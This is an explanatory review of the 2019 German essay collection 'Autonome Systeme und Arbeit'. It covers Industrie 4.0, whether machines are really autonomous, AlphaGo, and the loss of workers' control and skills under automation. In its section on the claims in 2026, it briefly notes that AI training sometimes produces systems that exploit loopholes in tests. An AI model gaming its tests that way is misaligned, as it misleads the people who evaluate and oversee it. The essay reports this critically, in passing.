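# "Autonome Systeme und Arbeit" (2019), edited by Hartmut Hirsch-Kreinsen and Anemari Karačić

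## What is the book, and which German debate did it join?

*Autonome Systeme und Arbeit* ("Autonomous Systems and Work") is a German-language collection of essays on what happens to workers when machines plan and decide more on their own. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić (2019) edited the book, which has about 300 pages and was published open access by transcript in Bielefeld. The opening chapter defines an autonomous system as a technical system that reaches a given goal without human intervention and without detailed programming for each situation. The self-driving car is a familiar example, and in factories the term covers adaptive robots, driverless transport vehicles and software that decides which machine makes which product and when. Some contributors dispute the word "autonomous".

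The book grew out of a conference in Düsseldorf on 25 January 2018, hosted by the Forschungsinstitut für gesellschaftliche Weiterentwicklung (FGW), a research institute that aims to start research-based public discussion of social and political problems. The FGW also helped pay for the book. Hartmut Hirsch-Kreinsen is an industrial sociologist who had by then retired from his chair at the Technical University of Dortmund. Anemari Karačić was a researcher at the FGW who worked on the digitalisation of work and on disability studies. The editors signed the foreword in autumn 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT.

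The nine chapters fall into three parts.

| Part | Authors | Field | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses and limits | Thomas Kuhn and Peter Liggesmeyer | Software engineering | Where are autonomous systems useful, and which technical problems stand in the way? |
| | Miloš Kravčík, Carsten Ullrich and Christoph Igel | Educational technology | How can AI fit training to each worker? |
| | Peter Brödner | Business informatics | What are the limits of such systems, and whose intelligence makes them work? |
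| Changing work | Detlef Gerst | Work research at the metalworkers' union IG Metall | Who controls the work, and which skills does it need? |
| | Norbert Huchler | Sociology of work | How should people and partly autonomous systems share tasks? |
| | Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer | Sociology of technology | What happens to a person's control and goals when a device takes over part of an action? |
| | Thomas Herrmann and Jan Nierhoff | Information and technology management | How can a firm check whether such a system fits its work? |
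| History and society | Martina Heßler | History of technology | How have ideas of autonomy and technology changed since the twentieth century? |
| | Christoph Hubig | Philosophy | Can a machine bear responsibility? |

Most of the chapters argue from concepts and other people's research. The clearest exception is the chapter by Herrmann and Nierhoff, who tried out their design rules on a database of reported problems.

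### The debate before the book

German engineers, ministries and business associations had for years been promoting networked production that largely steers itself under the name Industrie 4.0. The name, which refers to a fourth industrial revolution, is both a programme and a slogan. They presented it to a wide public at the Hannover trade fair in 2011 (Berger, Litsche and colleagues, 2026, *Strategiepapier des Forschungsbeirats Industrie 4.0*).

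Hirsch-Kreinsen (2014), in *Wandel von Produktionsarbeit*, gives the example of a development project in which each workpiece carries its own manufacturing data and some embedded software. The workpiece exchanges data with the machining stations to determine its route through the factory without a central plan. Older automation followed a fixed sequence that engineers had optimised in advance, which suits long runs of identical goods. The new kind was meant to cope with individual orders and short product lives. Hirsch-Kreinsen wrote that it was still mainly a technological vision in 2014.

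In his article, he examined what the vision would mean for production work. He had no new fieldwork, so he relied on earlier studies and his part in the expert discussions. He used the idea of the sociotechnical system, from British research of the early 1950s, in which technology, work organisation and people are interdependent parts of one system. On this view, nobody can predict a machine's effect on jobs by looking at the machine alone. The same control software can leave an operator with a few leftover checks, or give that operator planning tasks that a manager used to do.

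He expected forms of work organisation to range between two patterns. In a "polarised organisation", a few simple monitoring jobs remain at the bottom, and a growing group of specialists works well above the level of the old skilled worker. In a "swarm organisation", highly qualified people without fixed tasks organise themselves to deal with problems as they come up. He thought many high-tech plants were already close to the polarised pattern. Firms that keep it avoid the risk of changing their organisation and technology at the same time.

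Much of this revived an argument from the 1980s about computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM), the slogan then for linking design, planning and production by computer. That debate included the prospect of a factory without people. Hirsch-Kreinsen had co-written a study of CIM in mechanical engineering in 1990. Brödner, who wrote the most critical chapter in the first part of the 2019 volume, had set out two paths in a 1985 book: a "technocentric" one, in which machines take over whatever they can and people fill the gaps, and an "anthropocentric" one, in which designers start from what people do well. Hirsch-Kreinsen found the contrast still valid thirty years later. He added that social scientists also agreed that only a design in which people and machines complement each other would get the full economic benefit from the equipment. But those researchers already favoured such designs, and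 his article offers no comparison of plants to support the claim.

### The editors' argument

In their 2019 introduction, Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić move this debate from networked factories to artificial intelligence. They begin with the expectations for autonomous systems, citing an EU study that put the market at several hundred billion US dollars over the following years. Advocates foresaw fewer breakdowns, affordable custom products and a solution to the shortage of skilled workers. Almost as a matter of course, they also expected secure jobs and a better work-life balance.

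The editors class all this as a technology promise, a set of expectations that attracts money and support before anyone has shown the benefits. They take the concept from a 1998 essay by Harro van Lente and Arie Rip. Such a promise may well come true, but the concept focuses on what people do in the meantime, when ministries write strategies and companies invest because others believe in it. The editors cite nuclear energy, space travel and the "information society" as earlier cases, each of which came with forecasts of wide social benefit.

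The boldest part of the promise concerned tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words or rules. Plant operators use it when they notice from a sound, a smell or a vibration that something is wrong. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that we know more than we can tell, and the difficulty this creates for automation is called "Polanyi's paradox". Programmers have to write down rules, so a task whose rules nobody can state seemed safe from automation. Machine learning appeared to offer a way round this, because a system that learns from examples does not need the rules in advance. Influential computer scientists therefore expected that judgement, experience and even social interaction could be automated. The editors report this expectation without trying to refute it on technical grounds.

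They object instead to the step from what a technology can do to what it will do to work. Here they borrow from the economist Joseph Schumpeter and distinguish four stages:

1. invention;
2. innovation, in which an invention becomes a marketable product;
3. diffusion, in which the product spreads;
4. implementation or imitation, in which firms fit it to their own conditions.

They argue that the debate about digitalisation concentrates on the first two stages, while the last two determine how work changes. In those later stages, a firm decides whether to buy a system, which tasks to hand over to it and whom to train. In the 2014 article, Hirsch-Kreinsen expected that hardly any firms would build an intelligent factory on a greenfield site. Firms would instead add single systems to old plants and then spend a long time matching them to existing data, machines and habits.

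German employees have legal rights at this point through the works council, the elected body that represents the employees of a workplace. It has rights of information and co-determination, so management must inform it and on some matters needs its consent. Self-learning software makes these rights harder to use. *Splitter einer Zwischenevaluation* (Dreyer, Ottaiano and colleagues, 2024), a review essay on six books about digital work, reports the view of one contributor, Schröter, that about three quarters of the digital projects in firms merely catch up with technology that has existed for years. Self-learning systems, on this view, cannot be redesigned afterwards, and a works council has to settle the terms before they start running. If that is right, the stage that the editors consider decisive is also short.

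Three doubts follow in the introduction. One is that the systems firms used in 2018, such as networked plants and assistance systems (which support, instruct or monitor a person at work), had very little autonomy. Company representatives did not expect assembly-line robots to soon handle a growing variety of parts, work with soft materials or pick a loose part out of a bin.

Managers also pointed to high purchase and installation costs, uncertain returns, and further spending that nobody could estimate before the system ran properly. Small and medium-sized firms had the most reason to wait.

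The remaining doubt was whether people could still control such systems. Staff who watch a process from a distance gain too little experience of it to step in when it fails. Researchers have called this problem the "ironies of automation" since the 1980s. Opaque decisions by the system make it worse. The editors also list wider fears, including job losses, surveillance and unclear liability.

These doubts come from other studies and from what practitioners told researchers. The introduction contains no survey or cost figures of its own, so it shows that the objections existed and were plausible, but not how common the problems were. The editors are correspondingly careful, concluding that neither optimistic nor markedly pessimistic expectations had sufficient grounds and that the direction, intensity and reach of the change were hard to foresee. They also conclude that politics and business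 have to shape the outcome, and that society should debate which tasks to leave to machines. This forecast is nearly impossible to get wrong, so the doubts about autonomy, returns and control, which later events could contradict, are more informative.

### The debate since 2019

Hirsch-Kreinsen later applied the idea of the technology promise to the whole history of German AI. In *Technologieversprechen Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), he and Krokowski sought to explain its ups and downs since the 1970s. He also published a book that year, *Das Versprechen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* ("The Promise of Artificial Intelligence"). Faust (2024) summarises the book's four phases in a review. From the mid-1970s, AI was a niche subject in the new computer science departments. In the 1980s came commercial promises for "expert systems", programs that apply hand-written rules to a narrow field, but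 few firms adopted them and the community around them shrank. A quiet period of academic work followed. Since the 2010s, the promise has returned on a much broader base, driven by machine learning and extending beyond industry to medicine, education and public services.

The book explains why a promise can persist even after it has failed. The promise is vague enough for scientists, companies and politicians each to read their own interests into it, and its content can change over time. Hirsch-Kreinsen thought it likely that AI would gradually become ordinary through many small, useful applications. Faust recommends the book but criticises it for hardly mentioning investors, lenders and stock-market analysts, although private capital pays for much of the development. This omission matters in a theory about how expectations raise money.

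Dreyer and colleagues count Hirsch-Kreinsen's version of the sociotechnical approach among the most popular in German research on digital work, and Gehrken and Splett (2021) credit him with shaping that debate from early on. But Dreyer and colleagues also warn that researchers who treat the use of technology as open may lose sight of the conditions under which capitalist firms produce. The 2019 introduction is open to this criticism. It discusses costs and returns as reasons why firms hesitate to buy technology, but contains little about how competition pushes firms that do buy it towards one design of work rather than another.

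None of this praise is for the 2019 volume itself. Dreyer and colleagues review six other books, and Hirsch-Kreinsen's reputation comes from his many other publications.

The approach has entered official advice. The Forschungsbeirat Industrie 4.0, a research council that advises the federal ministries and works under the academy of engineering acatech, published a report on AI and industrial work in 2024. Two Fraunhofer institutes wrote it after interviews and workshops with 35 industry experts. According to Valve World Expo's *New report on the impact of AI on industrial work*, most companies were still planning or introducing AI, and only a few applications, mainly in quality control, were in productive use. The report warns that jobs in the middle of the skill range could disappear, much as the 2014 article had, and it recommends designing people, organisation and technology together.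 Council member Angelika Bullinger-Hoffmann was more hopeful about manufacturing. In acatech's *3 questions for Angelika Bullinger-Hoffmann about Artificial Intelligence and industrial work* (2024), she expected AI mainly to enrich human work there, for example by giving a planner several evaluated options to choose from.

The record so far supports the editors' economic doubts. Butollo (2025), in *Der Technologiewettlauf um Künstliche Intelligenz und seine Pathologien*, recalls a 2014 forecast that Industrie 4.0 would add 1.7 per cent a year to growth in six core sectors of the German economy. Actual growth fell far short, and productivity gains across industry largely failed to appear. New technology spread more readily in offices. Butollo cites a finding that about a quarter of German employees already used generative AI at work. Anyone with a browser can start using a chatbot, whereas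 a factory first needs shared data standards and costly integration. This contrast supports the editors' view that conditions outside the technology govern its spread, but it also shows how much their reasons for expecting slow change depended on the factory.

Butollo adds that Industrie 4.0 is discussed less now because of the excitement over AI. Its sponsors disagree. In a joint statement of September 2025, the research council and Plattform Industrie 4.0, the network of companies, unions, researchers and ministries behind the programme, called it the central guiding idea for German industry and said that guaranteeing the safety of production systems with AI components still needed research. The council's strategy paper of April 2026 reports shorter lead times and fewer stoppages at some companies, but also a great deal of unused potential. In it, Berger and colleagues describe a Germany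 of 2035 in which production plants assess and optimise their own processes. The programme's founders had originally promised something close to this for an earlier date. The paper lists Liggesmeyer as one of the council's speakers and Hirsch-Kreinsen among the participating experts.

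## Are the machines autonomous?

In the first chapter after the editors' introduction, the software engineers Thomas Kuhn and Peter Liggesmeyer define an autonomous system as the editors do, and add that it adapts to its situation. Two chapters later, Peter Brödner calls the word "autonomous" a fraudulent label. He disagrees with Kuhn and Liggesmeyer partly about the word and partly about what machines would be able to do.

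### Given goals and free choices

According to Kuhn and Liggesmeyer, programmers set the machine's goal. A self-driving car has to take its passengers to their destination by the best route, and the passengers decide whether that is the fastest, the most economical or the prettiest. The car then steers, brakes, picks its lane and finds a way round a blockage. It can also weigh its own goal against a shared one, for instance by letting a car in from a side road in a traffic jam. In a factory, such software would plan production and later also sell spare machine time and negotiate prices and delivery dates. Set-up and contract costs often make small orders unprofitable, and Kuhn and Liggesmeyer expect the software to change this.

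Kuhn and Liggesmeyer see narrow limits to the machines' autonomy. Every decision rests on measurable criteria and follows from an algorithm, whether that is a neural network, a set of hand-written rules or an optimisation model. Their example is a long motorway closure. A self-driving car stops in the queue and can change lanes if clearing work blocks its own, because its programmers included the concept of a lane change. Occasionally, though, the police turn the waiting cars round and send them back against the direction of travel to the nearest exit. If nobody programmed that possibility, the car will neither select it nor recognise the officer's instruction. Kuhn and Liggesmeyer conclude that responding sensibly to completely new situations will remain a human task.

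Brödner could accept most of this. In both chapters, people set the goal and the program limits what the machine can decide. Kuhn and Liggesmeyer use "autonomous" for the freedom that remains within those limits, while Brödner reserves the word for whoever sets the limits.

### Making such systems safe

Even this limited freedom causes trouble for safety engineers, whose established method is the fault tree. They start with an event they want to prevent, such as a robot arm hitting a worker, and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it, such as a light barrier and the emergency stop both failing. They then add safeguards against each combination. The method works if engineers can list what the machine might do and know how it responds to a given input in a given state. Kuhn and Liggesmeyer argue that neither condition holds for a system that makes its own decisions.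 It has too many possible behaviours to list in advance, and a neural network is too complex for anyone to predict its response from its internal state.

One remedy Kuhn and Liggesmeyer suggest is the "safety cage", which checks only the system's visible behaviour. A simple separate program might stop a robot whenever it moves too fast near a person, whatever the network has computed. Somebody still has to define unsafe behaviour beforehand. A cage that forbids driving against the traffic would prevent many motorway accidents, but it would also stop the car from obeying the police in their example.

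Systems that join up by themselves pose another difficulty. Self-driving cars might form a convoy that each car leaves at its own exit, so developers could not test every combination in advance. Kuhn and Liggesmeyer propose using digital twins, software models that hold the data of a real object and simulate its behaviour. Before the cars link up, their twins would link up in a simulation to check whether the convoy stays controllable and can reach a safe state. An existing standard, the Functional Mock-up Interface, allows models from different makers to run together in small time steps and exchange data.

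The twins also need common definitions, so that software from different makers interprets a value in the same way. Kuhn and Liggesmeyer admit that, in practice, joint simulations often fail because of problems with this data exchange. They report no trials of safety cages or convoys of twins, so the chapter is best read as a research agenda.

### Brödner's reply

Brödner begins by collecting excited statements about AI, including one by Google's chief executive that it matters more to humanity than fire or electricity. He objects that they credit the machine with its developers' achievements, and he supports this by examining the parts of a neural network.

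A neural network consists of connected nodes, usually in layers. Each node multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through an "activation function", which determines how strongly the node responds. Developers choose the layers and functions but do not write the weights. A learning algorithm finds these from examples, such as pictures with the correct labels. It measures the network's error as a single number, the loss, and changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

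new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

In symbols, this is W := W − η∇L. The slope, or gradient, is the rate at which the loss changes with a weight. If a weight is 0.5, the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. The algorithm repeats this step many times for all the weights.

Networks with many layers are hard to train in this way because of the "vanishing gradient". To find the slope for a weight in an early layer, the algorithm multiplies factors from all the later layers. These factors are often smaller than 1, so the product shrinks towards zero and the early layers hardly learn. The S-shaped activation function of many older networks contributes a factor of at most 0.25 per layer, which comes to less than a millionth over ten layers. Brödner infers that developers can overcome such problems only with tricks for each case,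 since they have no theory to guide them and no guarantee of success.

Brödner overstates the need for special tricks. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo, the Go program that he discusses at length. One of its networks had 13 layers and used rectifiers, activation functions that pass positive sums on unchanged and so do not shrink the gradient. Developers also use rectifiers in networks for many other tasks. Brödner's point about theory is stronger, because developers still choose much of a network's design by trial and error.

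Brödner also argues that networks are easy to mislead. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues used patterned glasses to attack face-recognition systems. The network treated the coloured pattern as part of the face and identified a man as the actress Milla Jovovich. Brödner reports 87.9 per cent "accuracy" for this mistake but doesn't explain whether that was the system's confidence or the share of pictures it got wrong. Either way, small changes to the input produced an error that few people would make.

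Such errors are hard to foresee because developers cannot follow the computation in detail or explain a result afterwards. The results are only probable and depend on data whose quality is often unknown. Brödner therefore wants independent institutions to inspect these systems, as they do other high-risk technology.

### What AlphaGo proved

AlphaGo was a harder case for Brödner, because many people took its victories over leading players as proof that machines had become more intelligent than humans. He answers that Go is a mathematical object whose rules define it completely, so in principle one could draw a tree of every possible game. In his view, it was certain from the start that some algorithm could beat any human player, and developers only needed enough skill and computing power to find it.

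The full tree is far too large to search, so AlphaGo samples it using Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many continuations from the current position and records how well each move turns out. Brödner calculates that 40 processors, each running 1,000 simulations a second for 60 seconds, can complete up to 2.4 million simulations per move. He adds that two neural networks, trained by playing against themselves, improve the search by assessing moves and positions.

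The original AlphaGo paper differs from Brödner's account. AlphaGo ran 40 search threads (parallel strands of one program) on 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors. Silver and colleagues estimate about 250^150 possible move sequences, while Brödner gives 200^150. Their figure is hundreds of trillions of times larger, though both are too large to search exhaustively. Brödner also calls the game NP-complete, but that term applies to families of problems of growing size, not to a single 19 × 19 board.

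His mistake about the networks matters more. The network that proposed moves during play had learned from 30 million positions from human games on a Go server, and predicted the expert's move 57 per cent of the time. Silver and colleagues also trained a version by self-play, which beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games. Yet the version trained on human games worked better inside the search, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. Of the networks used during play, only the one that estimated who was winning had learned from self-play games.

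AlphaGo therefore contained more human skill than Brödner thought. This supports his argument, but other results in the paper weaken it. Without any search, the self-play version won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Much of AlphaGo's strength thus lay in weights that no developer had written. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone, starting with random moves. Its developers supplied the rules, the learning method and the computers, but no examples of good play.

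The argument from rules is also incomplete. A perfect strategy exists in theory, but a program may not be able to find strong moves in the time available. According to Silver and colleagues, people had thought programs were at least a decade away from beating a professional.

### People and adaptive automata

Brödner goes on to contrast people with computers in general. His main points are these:

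| | Person | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Maintains itself through metabolism and communication | Built by people for particular purposes |
| Rules | Sets its own: autonomous | Runs by itself: automatic |
| Conduct | Acts with intentions and could act otherwise | Behaves as its program and data determine |
| Learning | Has language and learns by reflection | May adapt to its surroundings under an algorithm |
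| Ability | Has tacit knowledge, experience and judgement | Needs a formal description of the task and people who can put it to use |

Brödner supports the contrast with a historical example. In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony reorganised the calculation of mathematical tables in France by breaking the work down into simple additions and subtractions, which people carried out by following a form. Brödner sees that form as the earliest kind of algorithm. In his view, the intelligence lay in the design of the form, as it lies in the design of software today.

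Brödner also appeals to mathematical proofs from the 1930s. Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can derive every truth of arithmetic or decide which formulas are provable. Gödel's proof uses a formula that amounts to "this formula cannot be proved". Brödner takes our ability to see that it is true as evidence that people can always go beyond a formal system. This evidence is weak, because we can recognise the formula as true only if we assume that the system contains no contradictions, and a program can make the same assumption.

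Brödner concludes that so-called autonomous systems are adaptive automata. They adjust to their surroundings but do not set the rules for doing so. A network's structure, learning algorithm and data completely determine its behaviour, even when nobody can follow that behaviour.

### How the word changed its meaning

The historian Martina Heßler helps explain why the word "autonomy" causes trouble. For the ancient Greeks, it meant political freedom from foreign rule and tyranny. Immanuel Kant tied it to human reason, so that autonomous people determine their own conduct by judgement. Brödner's usage is close to Kant's.

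Twentieth-century critics of technology used the word "autonomy" differently. The French writer Jacques Ellul in 1954 and the German sociologist Helmut Schelsky in 1961 wrote about technology as a whole, including the habit of choosing whatever is most efficient. They thought technology developed by its own laws and people had to adapt. Schelsky feared that if there were always one technically best solution, politicians would have nothing left to decide. Heßler points out that these critics treated autonomy as power, which either people or technology could hold, and overlooked judgement, the core of Kant's idea.

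The debate about automation focused more on the workplace. In the nineteenth century, Andrew Ure welcomed machines that removed the irregularities of human work, while Karl Marx saw workers becoming appendages of the machine. In 1946, Del Harder, a vice-president at Ford, described a production process in which workpieces moved into, through and between machines without human handling. When machines also began to take over control in the 1950s, some observers expected workers to rise to supervisors who pressed buttons, and others expected that workers would no longer be needed.

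Today's engineers use autonomy in a narrower sense, to mean that a particular system solves a problem in an open environment without human intervention. Heßler illustrates the difference with a machine that the Swiss artist Jean Tinguely built in 1960 to destroy itself at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. During the performance its piano unexpectedly caught fire, and a fireman had to step in. Tinguely's machine was an automaton that ran through a fixed sequence. Heßler writes that an autonomous system would ideally have called the fire brigade, but it could not have asked whether destroying itself made sense.

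Heßler therefore prefers the term "machine autonomy" and asks which tasks people should hand over. Engineers usually describe the machine as a servant or partner and leave the last decision to a person. She doubts that this secures the human position, because people who cannot follow how a machine reached its preliminary decision lose some of the judgement their own autonomy depends on. She ends with the geologist Peter Haff, who regards people as components of a worldwide "technosphere" that they can influence locally but cannot steer as a whole.

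Heßler also quotes a 1963 remark by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky that counts against Brödner. Minsky accepted that computers do only what their instructions prescribe, but denied that the programmer must therefore know what will happen or deserve full credit for it. AlphaGo Zero fits this description well, because its developers built a system that learned to play far better than they could.

### The claims in 2026

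Brödner's conceptual claim still holds. People set the tasks and design the training of the AI agents of 2026, even though these agents can divide a task into steps, use other software and correct their own mistakes over long stretches of work. Training sometimes produces behaviour that nobody wanted, such as exploiting a loophole in a test, but the machine has not examined and adopted this unintended rule in Kant's sense. The claim is also very hard to refute, whatever machines achieve, because every program has developers. For the same reason it is a poor basis for forecasts, and the forecasts in these chapters have done badly.

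Kuhn and Liggesmeyer expected that only humans would be able to respond creatively to new situations. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and nobody had programmed the solutions. The motorway example is also out of date, because a general model that handles pictures and speech can work out what a police officer wants the waiting cars to do, even if no programmer foresaw the case. Before letting a car act on that conclusion, however, its makers need evidence that this is safe.

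Brödner predicted that methods developed for one task would hardly transfer to others. This was doubtful even when he wrote, since AlphaGo's developers had presented a single learning algorithm for chess, shogi and Go in December 2017. Language models are stronger evidence against his prediction because they are not limited to games with fixed rules. Developers first train a network to predict text, and after further training the same model can translate, write software and do mathematics.

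Brödner also rejected the idea that AI is a "general-purpose technology", the economists' term for something like electricity that spreads through the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. AI's range of uses is now strong evidence against his view. The gains for industry have been slower, as Butollo's account of German productivity shows, but this does not make his prediction right. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, the economists he accused of carelessness on this point, had argued that such gains arrive late because firms must first reorganise.

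Heßler's statement that no machine had passed the Turing test is also out of date. In the test, a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. In trials in 2025, judges picked a language model as the human more often than they picked the real person. This does not affect her argument, which depends on the difference between solving a problem and judging its purpose.

The warnings about opacity and error have held up much better. Researchers can trace some steps inside large language models but cannot fully explain how the models reach their answers. Models still produce confident false statements, and attackers can still manipulate them with carefully prepared inputs, much as Sharif and colleagues did with glasses. Mathematics partly escapes the problem because proof-checking software can verify every step of a proof, regardless of how the network found it. This is close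 to what Kuhn and Liggesmeyer wanted from a safety cage. Roads and factories have no equivalent because nobody can specify in advance the correct action for every situation.

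## What happens to workers' control and skills?

Companies that install autonomous systems still need people who can step in when something unforeseen happens. Gerst, the work researcher from IG Metall, asks how much say these people will keep over their work and whether they will still have the skills to take over.

### From tool to actor

Workers at a conventional machine tool turn an order into machine data, program the machine, watch it and correct it. Management sets the goals, but the workers decide how to reach them, and they can predict fairly well what the machine will do next. Gerst calls such a machine an object and an autonomous system an actor. The harder an autonomous system is to predict, the less its users can plan their own work, until they mostly adjust to what it does.

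He lists five ways of dividing authority, taken from earlier research on people and machines:

1. The machine supports a person in part of the task.
2. The machine acts only after a person has confirmed the action.
3. The machine acts by itself, but a person can veto the action.
4. The machine acts by itself and informs people only if they ask.
5. The machine ignores people.

Workers with a right of veto may have less control than the formal arrangement suggests, because a veto is of little use if they notice the decision too late or cannot judge it.

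Like the editors, Gerst holds that people choose how work is arranged. Planners often reorganise it before any machine arrives. To automate transport inside a factory, for instance, they first separate it from the production jobs that used to include it.

In 1974 Harry Braverman argued that companies perfect their control over workers by breaking up and deskilling their jobs, and later researchers added that companies choose technology for this purpose. Gerst disagrees. He thinks German manufacturers want to make many product variants safely, cheaply and flexibly, and need skilled staff to do so. Most planners overlook this, he adds, because they are engineers who design processes around the technology. Workers can lose skills through this neglect even if no company intends it.

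### Freedom under observation

Workers have usually had more freedom than the official plan allowed. No plan covers everything, so workers quietly corrected it, and supervisors who depended on these corrections gave them some leeway in return. Gerst sees a risk that algorithms will end this arrangement. Software can let workers choose their methods while checking whether they use that freedom in the company's interest. Control then becomes closer and costs the company less, and workers have no supervisor to negotiate with.

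He accepts that digital devices have already taken away nearly all of warehouse pickers' freedom at work. He had little evidence either way for most other jobs, because research on algorithmic control had produced little beyond questions and hypotheses.

Even so, Gerst expects most employees to keep their autonomy and do more demanding work, though not groups such as Uber drivers, Amazon's warehouse pickers and people paid to do small online tasks. He draws on the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who wrote that capitalism tries to reduce human activity to a minimum while constantly depending on it. Gerst concludes that companies will swing between tighter control and more independence for their staff.

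This optimism depends on machines failing often enough in ways that only people can fix. Gerst thought largely error-free autonomous technology existed only in niches. As machines become more reliable, companies need their workers' judgement less often, and the workers lose some of the bargaining power he counted on.

### Jobs and the power of works councils

Gerst reports a 2018 forecast by the IAB, the German institute for employment research, that digitalisation would eliminate 1.46 million jobs and create 1.4 million between 2020 and 2035. Occupations that run and maintain machines would lose 278,000 jobs, and administrative and commercial ones 268,000, while IT and the natural sciences would gain 149,000. The forecast predates generative AI, so its breakdown by occupation is now mainly of historical interest. Gerst also reports studies that predicted falling pay for people with a skilled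 worker's training. The Forschungsbeirat Industrie 4.0 was worried about the same middle range of skills in 2024.

Gerst concludes that, because people design the work, the outcome depends on who has power over the design. Works councils have considerable rights here but often cannot use them. Many companies give each department its own budget, so departments run unconnected projects and even senior managers lack an overview. A works council may learn of a project late and then find no manager who can make a binding decision about it. Its members have to write rules for technology that they hardly know and that usually changes faster than they can negotiate.

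Gerst recommends "process agreements", which guarantee the works council and the employees a say throughout an open-ended design process. These suit self-learning software because the employer and the works council do not have to settle every detail before the system starts running. Employees without a strong works council or a collective agreement depend on their employer's goodwill, unless their skills are scarce enough to give them power in the labour market. Gerst knows works councils well and his account is plausible, but he works for a union and does not compare workplaces with strong and weak councils.

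### The ironies of automation

Control also depends on skill, and automation can reduce skill even where nobody intends it to. Lisanne Bainbridge described the mechanism in 1983, and several chapters of the volume rely on her work. It runs as follows:

1. Engineers automate the tasks they can describe, which are usually the easier ones.
2. Operators practise these tasks less and spend more of their time watching.
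3. Their skill and attention decline.
4. The system fails, often in a situation that its engineers did not foresee.
5. An operator who is out of practice has to solve a hard problem quickly.

Brödner reports that people who suddenly have to take over from an automated system need seven to ten seconds to understand the situation. A car at 150 kilometres an hour would travel roughly 290 to 420 metres in that time. After an accident, he writes, investigators usually blame human error or a technical fault and miss the real cause, which is how designers divided the task between human and machine.

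The car example illustrates lost attention, which can affect even a driver with years of practice. Loss of skill is slower and harder to measure. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published some evidence of it in 2025. They studied nineteen experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, and looked only at examinations done without it. The share of these patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Still, the result fits Bainbridge's account and suggests that skills can fade within months.

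As remedies, Gerst proposes that companies train staff specifically for breakdowns and design production so that people regularly have to step into processes that could run without them. The second is a lot to ask of a company, because it would pay for automation and then give up some of the benefit.

Huchler found a related effect in conversations with people in charge of digitalisation at German health insurers. They hoped that software would eventually process up to 80 per cent of claims in the background. Clerks would then handle only complicated or contentious cases, without easy ones in between to give them a rest. Some might need higher qualifications and shorter spells of such work. New jobs also arise in training, checking and maintaining the software. Huchler reports that the amount of work stayed surprisingly constant overall, but he gives no staffing figures.

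### A system that instructs workers

Assistance systems promise to counter the loss of skill by teaching people while they work. Kravčík, Ullrich and Igel (2019), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in Bildungs- und Arbeitsräumen*, present an example called APPsist, which companies can connect to machines they already own. When something goes wrong, the system proceeds in this order:

1. It reads the machine's sensor data and recognises a state that matches a known problem.
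2. It looks up which maintenance procedure would solve the problem.
3. It checks which operators have permission to carry out that procedure.
4. It sends them instructions, manuals and background information on a mobile device.

Workers can follow the steps on a screen or overlaid on their view of the machine. The software compares the sensor data with what an operator does to check whether each action was right. Separate services recommend learning material that suits the person's longer-term goals. The developers hoped workers would gradually take on harder tasks, such as setting up a production unit or dealing with faults, and so relieve the shortage of skilled staff.

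The chapter reports no measurements of the system's effect on skills, so it is hard to tell whether workers learn from the instructions or merely carry them out. A useful test would compare how well people who had used the system and people who had not could repair a machine without it.

In a test of this kind published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, to solve tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz without AI afterwards, this half scored 50 per cent on average, and the others scored 67 per cent. The AI users were not significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did better in the quiz than those who let it write the code, although the researchers did not assign people to these ways of working. Programming is very different from machine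 maintenance, but the result gives companies a reason to separate quick instructions from learning, as APPsist's designers did, and to check that workers use both.

Gerst points out that a system can adapt its help to an individual worker only if it collects data about that worker, and that managers may be tempted to use this data to sort staff by performance. Kravčík, Ullrich and Igel want learners to know what data the system holds about them, and call for clear privacy rules. Their chapter does not discuss how workers could enforce such rules against an employer.

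### Two kinds of adaptation

Huchler uses the example of smart glasses to show how much depends on the employer. In an assembly plant, the glasses can prescribe and check a worker's every movement. Or they can inspect the finished work at intervals the worker chooses and give information on request, without passing anything to the people who assess performance.

He calls the prevailing approach "assimilating adaptivity". Such a system adjusts to its surroundings by translating them into data and rules, leaving out whatever does not fit. People then start adapting to the machine. If employers use facial analysis in job interviews, for example, applicants will practise the expressions the software scores highly. Self-driving cars are easiest to introduce where every vehicle has compatible equipment and people cross only at traffic lights.

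Huchler recommends "complementary adaptivity", in which person and machine share the work flexibly and keep their different strengths. He bases this on studies of tacit knowledge, which began in chemical plants, and argues that designers should leave room for such knowledge. He also warns against making machines resemble people. A transport robot that always stops, or always swerves the same way, is easier to work beside than one designed to interpret workers' movements.

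Huchler's own example of a robot arm shows why tacit knowledge may not protect jobs. A person fitting a cylinder into a tight hole jiggles it until it slides in. The robot needs many attempts to learn the movement, but can then repeat it faster than any human and transfer it to other robots. Huchler calls this a "functional equivalent" because the machine achieves the same effect in a different way. An employer who cares only about the effect can therefore replace the worker without reproducing the worker's knowledge. Huchler replies that something always gets lost, such as flexibility or the small unofficial tasks that neighbouring departments then have to take over.

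In a complementary system, the machine would hand over control and later take it back at almost any point, planned or not. Huchler admits in a footnote that any digital system needs an architecture that allows such handovers, and he describes no working example. The ironies of automation apply here too, because a person who takes over at an unplanned moment needs recent practice and a clear picture of the situation.

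### Eight rules of thumb

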